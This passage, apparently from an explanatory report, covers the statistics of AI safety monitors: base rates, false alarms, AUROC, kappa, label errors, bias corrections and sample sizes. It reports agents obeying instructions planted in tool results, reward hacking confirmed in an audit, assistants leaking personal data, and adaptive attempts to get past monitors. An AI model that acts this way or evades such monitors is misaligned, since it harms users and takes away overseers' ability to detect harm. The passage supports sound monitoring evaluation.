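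Suppose the invented monitor flags 5.5% of honest failures and 0.5% of honest successes. If 10% of honest runs fail, its overall false alarm rate is 1%. If the agents then get harder tasks and 30% of honest runs fail, the rate doubles to 2%, even though the monitor still flags the same share of failures and the same share of successes.

### What the absence of an alarm shows

In this example, 99.99% of all trajectories are harmless. A developer whose monitor raised alarms at random could still report that 99.99% of unflagged trajectories are harmless, which sounds reassuring. The hypothetical monitor's actual figure is 99.999%. A monitor that caught only half the harmful trajectories would score 99.995%, and few readers would notice the difference.

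When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means there was no intrusion, whatever the detector's recall. Axelsson calls this the "base-rate fallacy in reverse". Counting the harmful trajectories that go unflagged is more informative, because it shows that the monitor reduces their number from 100 to 10.

Raw agreement has the same weakness. In deployment, the invented monitor gives the right verdict on 99.0% of trajectories, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99%. Erbacher argues that accuracy is irrelevant in network security because it gives a harmless packet that the detector correctly ignores the same weight as an attack that it catches.

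### What low precision does to the response

High recall is evidence of safety only if staff act on correct alarms in time, and low precision makes that harder. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, notes that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee a system.

Erbacher estimated how many analysts a network detector might need. He considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. Such a detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. The estimate assumes that someone examines every flagged packet separately. Erbacher says the problem is smaller for detectors that analyse whole network sessions, and software might remove duplicate alarms before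 anyone reads them.

The invented monitor needs far fewer staff. If one person can check 12 alarms an hour, checking its 10,089 monthly alarms takes about 840 hours, or the work of about five people. But only one alarm in 112 is correct, so each person would see a correct one about once every nine hours of work. An agent's trajectory can take much longer to check than a network alert. If each trajectory takes half an hour, the developer needs about 32 people, and each would see a correct alarm once every 56 hours.

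Axelsson believed that low precision would soon "teach" a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He compared this to burglar alarms, which security specialists have long known to be easier to defeat in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms. He offered no measurements of security officers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it could matter a lot. In the earlier example, where staff stopped the agent in time after 80% of correct alarms, 29 harmful events a month went unstopped. If tired reviewers acted in time on only 50%, 56 would go unstopped, with no change in the monitor's recall.

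Low precision matters less when false alarms do little harm. If acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit B and acting on a false one does harm C, then acting on every alarm does more good than harm when precision is above C / (B + C). *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a monitor that makes a language model rethink a reasoning step. More than 70% of these alarms could be wrong and the model's accuracy would still improve. For the invented monitor, the benefit of acting on a correct alarm would have to be at least 111 times the harm of acting on a false one. Pausing an agent for a few minutes may well meet that condition, but suspending a customer's account may not.

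*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in network security, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Running monitors in series reduces this problem. A second monitor with the same recall and false alarm rate, and independent errors, would keep 81 of the correct alarms and about 100 of the false ones. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

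A developer can also choose a stricter threshold. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, compared with one per 99 for the invented monitor. The alert count does not show how many harmful trajectories OpenAI's monitor missed.

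### Steps, trajectories and repeated attempts

A false alarm rate can refer to a single step, a whole trajectory or a task that the agent attempts several times. If a monitor checks each step of a harmless trajectory separately and any alarm stops the agent, the trajectory has many chances to trigger a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of p per step and n independent steps, the rate per trajectory is:

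1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% error rate per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 1% over ten steps, the monitor needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

Steps are rarely independent, though. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, in general, the false-alarm rate per trajectory is at least p and at most n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller). For ten steps at 5%, it could be anywhere from 5%, if the same trajectories trigger an alarm at every step, to 50%, if no trajectory triggers more than one. A larger sample of individual steps would not narrow this range, so the developer has to measure false alarms on whole trajectories.

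Recall is also ambiguous, because it can be measured per step or per trajectory. Suppose an agent steals data in four harmful steps, and the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each. If the chances are independent, the monitor flags at least one step 94% of the time. If the steps are so alike that it flags either all of them or none, that figure falls to 50%. If the data leave the company at the third step, only alarms on the first two steps can prevent the theft, so the useful recall is 75% even with independent chances. A safety case should count a harmful trajectory as caught only if an alarm comes early enough for staff to act.

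A monitor may catch some harmful trajectories by accident. If it flagged 5% of steps at random, it would flag at least one step in about 40% of ten-step trajectories, whether or not they were harmful. Someone who scored only the harmful trajectories would credit it with 40% recall. In practice, a reviewer might open one of those harmful trajectories, see that the flagged step was harmless and dismiss the alarm.

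The base rate also depends on what is counted. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that assist with work, reports an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed reward hacking in four, or about one in 1,100. All four came from repeated runs of one task, so they could count as four harmful trajectories or as one flawed task. A monitor that caught all four would show only that it can detect one kind of hack. The auditors confirmed a case only when they could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, so the true number may be higher.

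### AUROC and performance at one threshold

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors, but it gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a harmless case. When harm is rare, a developer must set the alarm threshold high enough that only the highest-scoring harmless cases trigger it, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many harmful cases they catch at such a threshold.

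Suppose one monitor scores 10% of harmless trajectories above every harmful one and the other 90% below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it catches no harmful trajectories at any threshold with a false alarm rate below 10%. A second monitor scores 80% of harmful trajectories above every harmless one and cannot distinguish the other 20% from harmless ones. Its AUROC is also 0.90 (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5), but it can catch 80% of harmful trajectories with no false alarms.

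A high AUROC does not guarantee any recall at a low false alarm rate. In extreme cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 could have zero recall at a false alarm rate of 5%, because up to 8% of harmless cases could score higher than every harmful one. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 could have zero recall at a false alarm rate of 0.009%, the rate at which half of the invented monitor's alarms would be correct.

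### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested how far real monitors with a high AUROC can serve as alarms. The audit covers four prediction tasks:

- **Models Under Pressure (MUP):** whether an input to a model concerns a high-stakes situation.
- **LASR:** whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will obey a malicious instruction planted in the result of a tool call. The agent attempts each case ten times.
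- **ST-WebAgentBench (ST-Web):** whether an agent that operates customer-management software through a browser will fail its task.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only observable information, such as the text of the request, with an activation probe and with a combination of the two. In every task except MUP, the first monitor also used forecasts from a larger language model.

Gao set thresholds on a separate group of calibration cases. For each monitor, he chose the threshold that flagged the most cases while keeping the false alarm rate within 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence, if the test cases came from the same population. He then applied it unchanged to the test cases. He also required a useful monitor to catch at least 80% of positive cases, meaning those with the outcome it was meant to predict. The table gives the share of positive cases caught, followed by the actual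 false alarm rate in brackets.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | Observable | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| MUP | Probe | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| MUP | Combined | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Observable | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| LASR | Probe | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
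| LASR | Combined | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Observable | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo | Probe, average of tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |
| ST-Web | Observable | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| ST-Web | Probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
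| ST-Web | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo probe that averages activations over the whole request has an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction, and at the 10% setting it detected four. Part of the gap may arise because this AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection figures count cases of up to ten attempts. Gao had designated this probe as a secondary analysis in advance, so he did not pick it for its bad result.

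The three main AgentDojo monitors caught one or two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and more than half at the 10% setting. At the 10% setting, they also raised more false alarms than planned, on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with at least one safe attempt (18.7–20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets of cases almost certainly differed in some way that affected the scores, although the code and thresholds were identical.

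False alarms were also uneven across applications. At the 5% setting, the observable monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false alarm rate there was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

The share of harmful cases caught also depended on how many attempts were counted. At the 5% setting, the observable monitor caught 2 of 38 harmful cases when Gao counted all ten attempts at each case, and 5 of 14 when he counted only the first and recalculated the threshold. More attempts mean more chances for the agent to do harm, but also more chances for safe attempts to trigger false alarms, which raises the threshold.

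ST-Web had only 23 harmless calibration cases, but Gao's procedure needs at least 59 for the 5% setting and 29 for the 10% setting. It therefore set no threshold, and the monitors raised no alarms. A report could mistakenly list this as a false alarm rate of 0%.

Probes still helped in two of the four tasks. With thresholds set to allow a 5% false alarm rate, adding a probe to the observable monitor raised the share of positive cases caught by 26 percentage points in MUP and 11 in LASR. About a fifth of the LASR test requests had also appeared in its training data, but the probe still helped when Gao excluded them. None of these monitors reached the 80% target. The shortfall in MUP may be partly due to cautious thresholds, since the combined monitor's actual false alarm rate was 0.7%.

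In an additional experiment on LASR, the probe with the higher AUROC performed worse as an alarm. Gao trained a probe specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. This training lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the probe caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This evidence is weaker than the main results because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

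Gao concludes that none of the four tasks supports a claim that the monitor works as an alarm, and he proposes a checklist for claims about monitors. The audit has one author and uses small models, and its AgentDojo test covers a single type of attack, with 38 harmful cases instead of the planned minimum of 40. Gao had seen earlier results for MUP and LASR before he analysed them, and he did not measure how much effort people need to review alarms. The four tasks are not a random sample, so their results do not show how often activation probes fail in practice.

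## Agreement with human labels

All the figures so far depend on human reviewers' labels of which trajectories were harmful. Some developers report only how often the monitor agrees with those labels. When harmful trajectories are rare, a monitor can agree with reviewers almost all the time and still miss most of the ones they labeled harmful.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose reviewers and a monitor (not the one from the earlier example) examine the same 1,000 trajectories.

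| | Reviewers: harmful | Reviewers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Monitor did not flag | 15 | 975 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The monitor's labels match the reviewers' on 980 of the 1,000 trajectories, or 98%. But the monitor flagged only 5 of the 20 trajectories that the reviewers labeled harmful, so its recall is 25%. A monitor that flagged nothing would also match the reviewers' labels 98% of the time.

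Kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the monitor and the reviewers would agree if each gave the same number of "harmful" verdicts, but at random. Here the monitor calls 1% of trajectories harmful and the reviewers call 2% harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of cases and "harmless" in 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02%, for a total of 97.04%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704) = 0.32. The monitor that never raises an alarm also has 98% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0.

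Kappa can't replace recall, because it doesn't depend on which rater is the monitor. If the monitor alone had flagged 15 trajectories and the reviewers alone had flagged 5, kappa would still be 0.32, but recall would be 5 out of 10, or 50%.

Some statisticians see low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox that a better measure should remove. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example in which two raters each put 5 of 100 cases in the rarer category but never choose the same ones. They agree on 90% of cases, but kappa is −0.05. Two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and Bangdiwala's B-statistic, are about 0.89, and the paper recommends the B-statistic because it is more stable. That stability is a disadvantage if the rare category is the one that matters. Both alternatives are 0.98 for the table of 1,000 trajectories, and also for a monitor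 that never raises an alarm.

A simpler option is to report agreement separately for each category. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" verdicts from the two raters. In the table, positive agreement is 10 / 30, or 33%, while agreement on harmless cases, calculated the same way, is 99%.

### What counts as a good kappa

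Kappa depends heavily on the base rate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked 60 dogs for an eye abnormality and decided which were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but only one of those agreements was a rejection, and kappa was 0.18. The paper also gives an altered version of the data, in which the examiners agreed on 27 acceptances and 26 rejections. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

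The same thing happens to the invented monitor from the earlier sections if it keeps its 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate. The last column uses a popular scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977).

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Label on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 0.89 | Almost perfect |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.89 | Almost perfect |
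| 1% | 98.9% | 0.62 | Substantial |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.15 | Slight |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 0.02 | Slight |

The low values at the bottom reflect the monitor's low precision when harm is rare, not just a quirk of the formula. But a reader who saw only the word "slight" might conclude that the monitor misses most harm, even though it catches 90%.

Landis and Koch called the divisions between their kappa labels "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Yet *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, found that most studies interpret kappa with this scale.

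McHugh argues in *Biochemia Medica* that the scale is too lenient for health research and that any kappa below 0.60 shows inadequate agreement. The invented monitor would meet that threshold at a base rate of 1% and miss it at 0.1%, although it detects harm equally well at both. McHugh also doubts kappa's model of chance, which assumes that raters guess independently on every case. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, says that how much agreement is good enough depends on how the assessment will be used. For a safety case, this is a reason to set limits on recall and the false alarm rate directly, and to report kappa only with the full two-by-two table.

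### Whether the reviewers are right

An agreement figure can measure agreement among reviewers or between the monitor and the reviewers. Neither shows whether the reviewers are right. Kowalska and colleagues point out that two raters can have a high kappa because both are accurate or because both make the same mistakes.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations and looked for defects, without seeing any automated verdicts. They agreed on 72 conversations (90%), with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

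Differences between annotators can greatly change measured recall. A monitor that flagged the same 9 conversations as the second annotator would have 100% recall against that annotator's labels and 53% (8 of 15) against the other's. If a safety case relies on a single reviewer's labels, readers cannot tell how much the result depends on the choice of reviewer.

### Label errors when harm is rare

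Suppose reviewers read all 1,000,000 trajectories in the invented developer's month. They recognise all 100 harmful ones but also mislabel 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 5,000, as harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful trajectories. If its false alarms are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, it also flags 1% of the mislabelled ones, or about 50. Its measured recall is then 140 / 5,100, or about 3%, although its true recall is 90%.

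Measured recall is much higher if the monitor flags the same harmless trajectories that reviewers mislabel as harmful. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a month, so these could include all 5,000 mislabelled trajectories. Its measured recall would then be 99.8%. Even a monitor that missed all 100 harmful trajectories could reach 98% by flagging the mislabelled ones.

At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers would mislabel only about one of the 200 harmless trajectories in the developer's validation set. But if reviewers with these error rates had picked the set's 200 trajectories labeled harmful out of real traffic, only about 4 of them would actually be harmful.

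A second review of everything labelled harmful can remove many of these errors. In one batch of conversations, Zhang and colleagues asked a second reviewer to refute each finding. That reviewer confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems and explicitly refuted 22. In the invented example, a second review with the same error rate would leave about 25 wrong labels out of 5,000, and measured recall would rise from 3% to 72%. This assumes the second reviewer doesn't tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

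Rechecking trajectories labelled harmful doesn't find harm that the reviewers missed, and missed harm can make recall look too high. Suppose the reviewers never mislabel a harmless trajectory, but 40 of 100 harmful ones use a method of data theft that neither they nor the monitor recognises. The reviewers label the other 60 as harmful, and the monitor flags 54 of them. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 54%.

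This kind of blind spot is likely if the developer trained the monitor on the reviewers' past labels, or gave both the same written description of harm. Extra reviewers with the same instructions may not help. Planted test cases are a better check, because the developer knows the answer without having to judge the trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues argue that correcting errors in their human labels could only widen the gap between their automated checks and human review. That is true of defects that both overlooked. But if the reviewers recorded a defect that wasn't there, the automated checks would appear to have missed it, exaggerating the gap.

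### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula for unstopped events needs the number of harmful cases, which a developer can't count directly. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and researchers have recently applied it to AI systems that grade other AI systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways a case can receive a positive verdict. The share of cases that the monitor flags (p) depends on recall (r), the false alarm rate (f) and the base rate (b):

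p = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating r and f from a calibration set, which is a sample with human labels. The correction works only under certain conditions:

- The monitor flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.
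- The labels in the calibration set are correct, and that set is independent of the cases to which the developer applies the correction.
- Recall and the false alarm rate are the same in both sets.
- The monitor flags at least a share f of all cases. Otherwise the estimate is negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a typical application. The researchers used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results on a set of 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were constant across the set. If the classifier labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, they set the estimate to zero.

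The correction allows the base rate to differ between the calibration set and real use. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations with varied base rates, in which the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper also notes that the estimate becomes less precise as the difference between recall and the false alarm rate shrinks.

The invented monitor's detection rate (90%) is far above its false alarm rate (1%), but the correction is still of little use to its developer. The monitor flags 1.0089% of trajectories, and (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives the right answer, 0.01%, or 100 harmful trajectories a month. But the 1% false alarm rate comes from 2 false alarms in 200 harmless test cases. With one false alarm, the estimate would have been about 5,700 harmful trajectories, and with three, about −5,500. When harm is rare, nearly all alarms are false,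 so a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate by far more than the actual number of harmful trajectories.

Impossible estimates also occur in practice. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which measures the accuracy of AI graders, 30 of 35 corrected values were above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI systems recommend items that aren't in a shop's or website's catalogue. For one catalogue with only three labelled examples of such items, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

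A developer may also want to reuse a calibration set after replacing the agents' model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says this requires the grader to have the same error rates on both models' outputs. Those rates can easily differ if the new model makes different mistakes or hides them better.

### How researchers validate language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another AI system's output. The language-model reviewers that developers use as monitors are one example. Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a small sample.

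For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), one person labelled 50 answers from each model for each of three types of factual question. The judge's labels matched this person's on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of answers for the three types. Those are strong results for the task, but with only one annotator, we can't tell whether a second person would have chosen the same labels.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had human raters score AI systems' reasoning about 170 events on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced it or how the judge had scored it. More than 94% of their ratings were within one point of the judge's, and the average difference was 0.42 points. The average is more informative because the one-point margin is lenient. A judge that gave everything a 3 would be within one point of every rating from 2 to 4.

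Blinding matters because people may defer to a verdict they have seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. The judge's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled out, shifting the estimated rate by only 4 percentage points. A judge like this could be good enough for estimating a rate, but a monitor has to be right about individual cases.

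Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the problems found by human reviewers also triggered a failure at a company's automated gate. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although a human reviewer had confirmed 23 defects in them. If a gate flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated defect rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate.

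The judge had flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of these described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. But the judge could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero recall therefore describes the company's whole pipeline and is weak evidence of how well language models recognise defects. A safety case that cited only the judge's agreement with humans would miss this failure.

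The study covers one company's agent, and its test conversations include many of the problems the gate handles worst. The 23 defects also rest mainly on one analyst's judgement. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but other developers could also fail to connect a judge's findings to a response.

### Cases with several defensible labels

Careful reviewers can disagree about a label without either being wrong. If an agent deletes temporary files that nobody asked it to delete, one reviewer may call this harmful and another may call it harmless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when reviewers must choose one label for such cases. A reviewer who finds both labels reasonable has to pick one, and people and language models may pick differently.

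Suppose 80 of 100 trajectories are clear and 20 are borderline, and reviewers mark all the borderline ones harmless. Monitor A also marks the borderline ones harmless but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Monitor B gets every clear case right but flags the borderline ones. Monitor A agrees with the reviewers on 90% of trajectories and monitor B on 80%, so a developer who chose the monitor with the highest agreement would pick the one that gets clear cases wrong. If reviewers could mark both labels as reasonable for borderline cases, monitor B would score 100% and monitor A 90%.

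Guerdan and colleagues compared two methods of choosing judges on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. Judges chosen by the usual single-label method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with labels that allowed several answers. The 31% is a maximum, so the typical difference is smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses in attention, and the effect of having to choose one answer. It also treats the share of raters needed to label a case positive as a policy decision. If 40% of reviewers would call a trajectory harmful, it is labelled harmful under a 25% threshold but not under a majority rule, so a monitor that fails to flag it loses recall only under the 25% threshold. A developer should therefore choose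 the rule before measuring recall and state it in the safety case.

### A biased benchmark that two judges approved

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), which is mainly about how much any monitor can detect from a single transcript, reports a case from the development of its benchmark. The benchmark tests whether monitors can tell that an AI assistant has given a user someone else's personal data. In each of 40 scenarios, the assistant states either the user's own value for some field or another customer's. For the test to work as intended, nothing in the transcript should reveal whose value it is.

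Xu asked two frontier language models to check an early version, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then revealed a bias that both had missed. In 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-tier one. If the order were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.003% of the time. A monitor could therefore beat chance by guessing that large values were leaks.

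Xu rebuilt the benchmark so that a virtual coin flip decided which value belonged to the user. Three of the paper's findings then failed:

- One model had seemed to stay at chance whatever help it received, but it reached 79% accuracy on the new version.
- Reasoning had seemed to make monitors worse, but the effect reversed.
- Models that could see the user's true value had seemed to reach 90% accuracy, but this fell to 68.2%. They had partly relied on the size of the values.

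Xu concludes that even unanimous approval by judges is not evidence that a benchmark is sound, and that researchers should prove soundness or test for bias mechanically. The episode involves only two judges and one benchmark, with no comparison to human reviewers, who might also have missed the bias. Each scenario looked plausible by itself, and the pattern was visible only across many scenarios.

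## How much data a recall claim needs

Even if every label in the developer's validation set is correct, the monitor's 90% recall is uncertain because it was measured on only 200 harmful trajectories.

### Confidence intervals for the invented monitor

A confidence interval is a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a test result. For a count such as 180 out of 200, the exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934), which here runs from 85.0% to 93.8%. A monitor with a true recall of 85.0% would flag 180 or more of the 200 cases only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 93.8% would flag 180 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If many developers calculated intervals this way from independent test cases, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

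The same calculation for 2 false alarms in 200 harmless cases gives 0.12% to 3.57%. In a month with 100 harmful trajectories and 999,900 harmless ones, the limits mean:

| | At the lower limit | As measured | At the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.0% | 90% | 93.8% |
| Harmful trajectories missed | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| False alarm rate | 0.12% | 1% | 3.57% |
| False alarms | about 1,200 | 9,999 | about 36,000 |

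The test narrows recall down fairly well, but the upper limit for false alarms is about 30 times the lower limit. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the developer might need anywhere from 4 to 113 reviewers.

*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial tool that detects harmful messages, accounts for this uncertainty by calculating precision from the lower limit for recall and the upper limit for the false alarm rate. For the invented monitor in deployment, this method gives a precision of 0.24%, compared with 0.9% from the measured rates.

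Many published error bars use a simpler normal approximation. For the monitor's false alarm rate, it gives an interval from −0.4% to 2.4%, although a rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated evaluations. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a system gets every case right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. In a safety case, a slightly too wide interval errs on the cautious side. The choice matters little here, since the Wilson interval for the monitor's recall is 85.1% to 93.4%.

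The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of harmful cases in the test. If a monitor catches 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If it catches 1,800 of 2,000, its measured recall is also 90%, but the interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. Adding harmless cases to the test does not narrow the interval for recall.

### Tests without a miss

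For a miss rate well below 10%, the best result a developer can hope for is a test in which the monitor misses nothing. If the true miss rate is m, the monitor catches all of n independent harmful cases with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the developer needs a test that a monitor with miss rate m would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

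For a miss rate of 5%, n is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly above 5%. The last column gives the number of cases needed if the monitor misses one of them.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate after n cases without a miss. By the same arithmetic, Gao needed 59 harmless cases to set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate.

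*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these bounds to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output. One widely used test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmlessly to all of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. Kaur therefore recommends that developers publish the upper limit instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

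A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 cases and so failing the test. A developer who hopes to claim a miss rate below 5% should therefore collect more than the minimum number of cases.

The bound also assumes that the developer fixes the number of cases in advance and reports every test. Suppose a developer tries 14 versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 5%, on a fresh set of 59 cases each time. There is about a 50% chance that at least one version catches all 59 of its cases. If the developer reports only that version's result, the claim of 95% confidence is false.

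### Variants of the same incident

These calculations assume that test cases are independent. Suppose instead that the developer made the 200 harmful trajectories from 20 real incidents, writing ten variants of each by changing file names and wording. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on all variants of an incident, the test shows only that it caught 18 incidents and missed 2. The interval for recall is then 68% to 99%, the same as for 20 independent trajectories. Similarly, 59 rewordings of one attack can amount to a single case, and catching a single case supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 95%.

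Variants are usually somewhat alike, without being interchangeable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the statistical adjustment for this as a "sliding scale" between treating each group as one observation and treating every case as independent. A common approximation divides the number of cases by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of variants per incident and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 trajectories carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much as 36 independent ones. Kaur cautions against using this effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a count of independent cases, and recommends a model that represents the grouping by incident directly.

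The adjustment can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses from versions of Google's Gemini models, but these came from only 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716. The paper's published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, although its main effects kept their direction in an analysis that allowed for the repeated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. For one of its measurements, counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample more than a hundredfold.

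A report can also mix up the units it counts. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a response worse than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. These figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with at least one such response, but they don't give the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

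If a human expert testing a monitor sends 100 messages to get past it and adapts each to the previous result, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A safety case should therefore give the number of separate incidents or campaigns as well as the number of trajectories.

### Why checking alarms cannot measure recall

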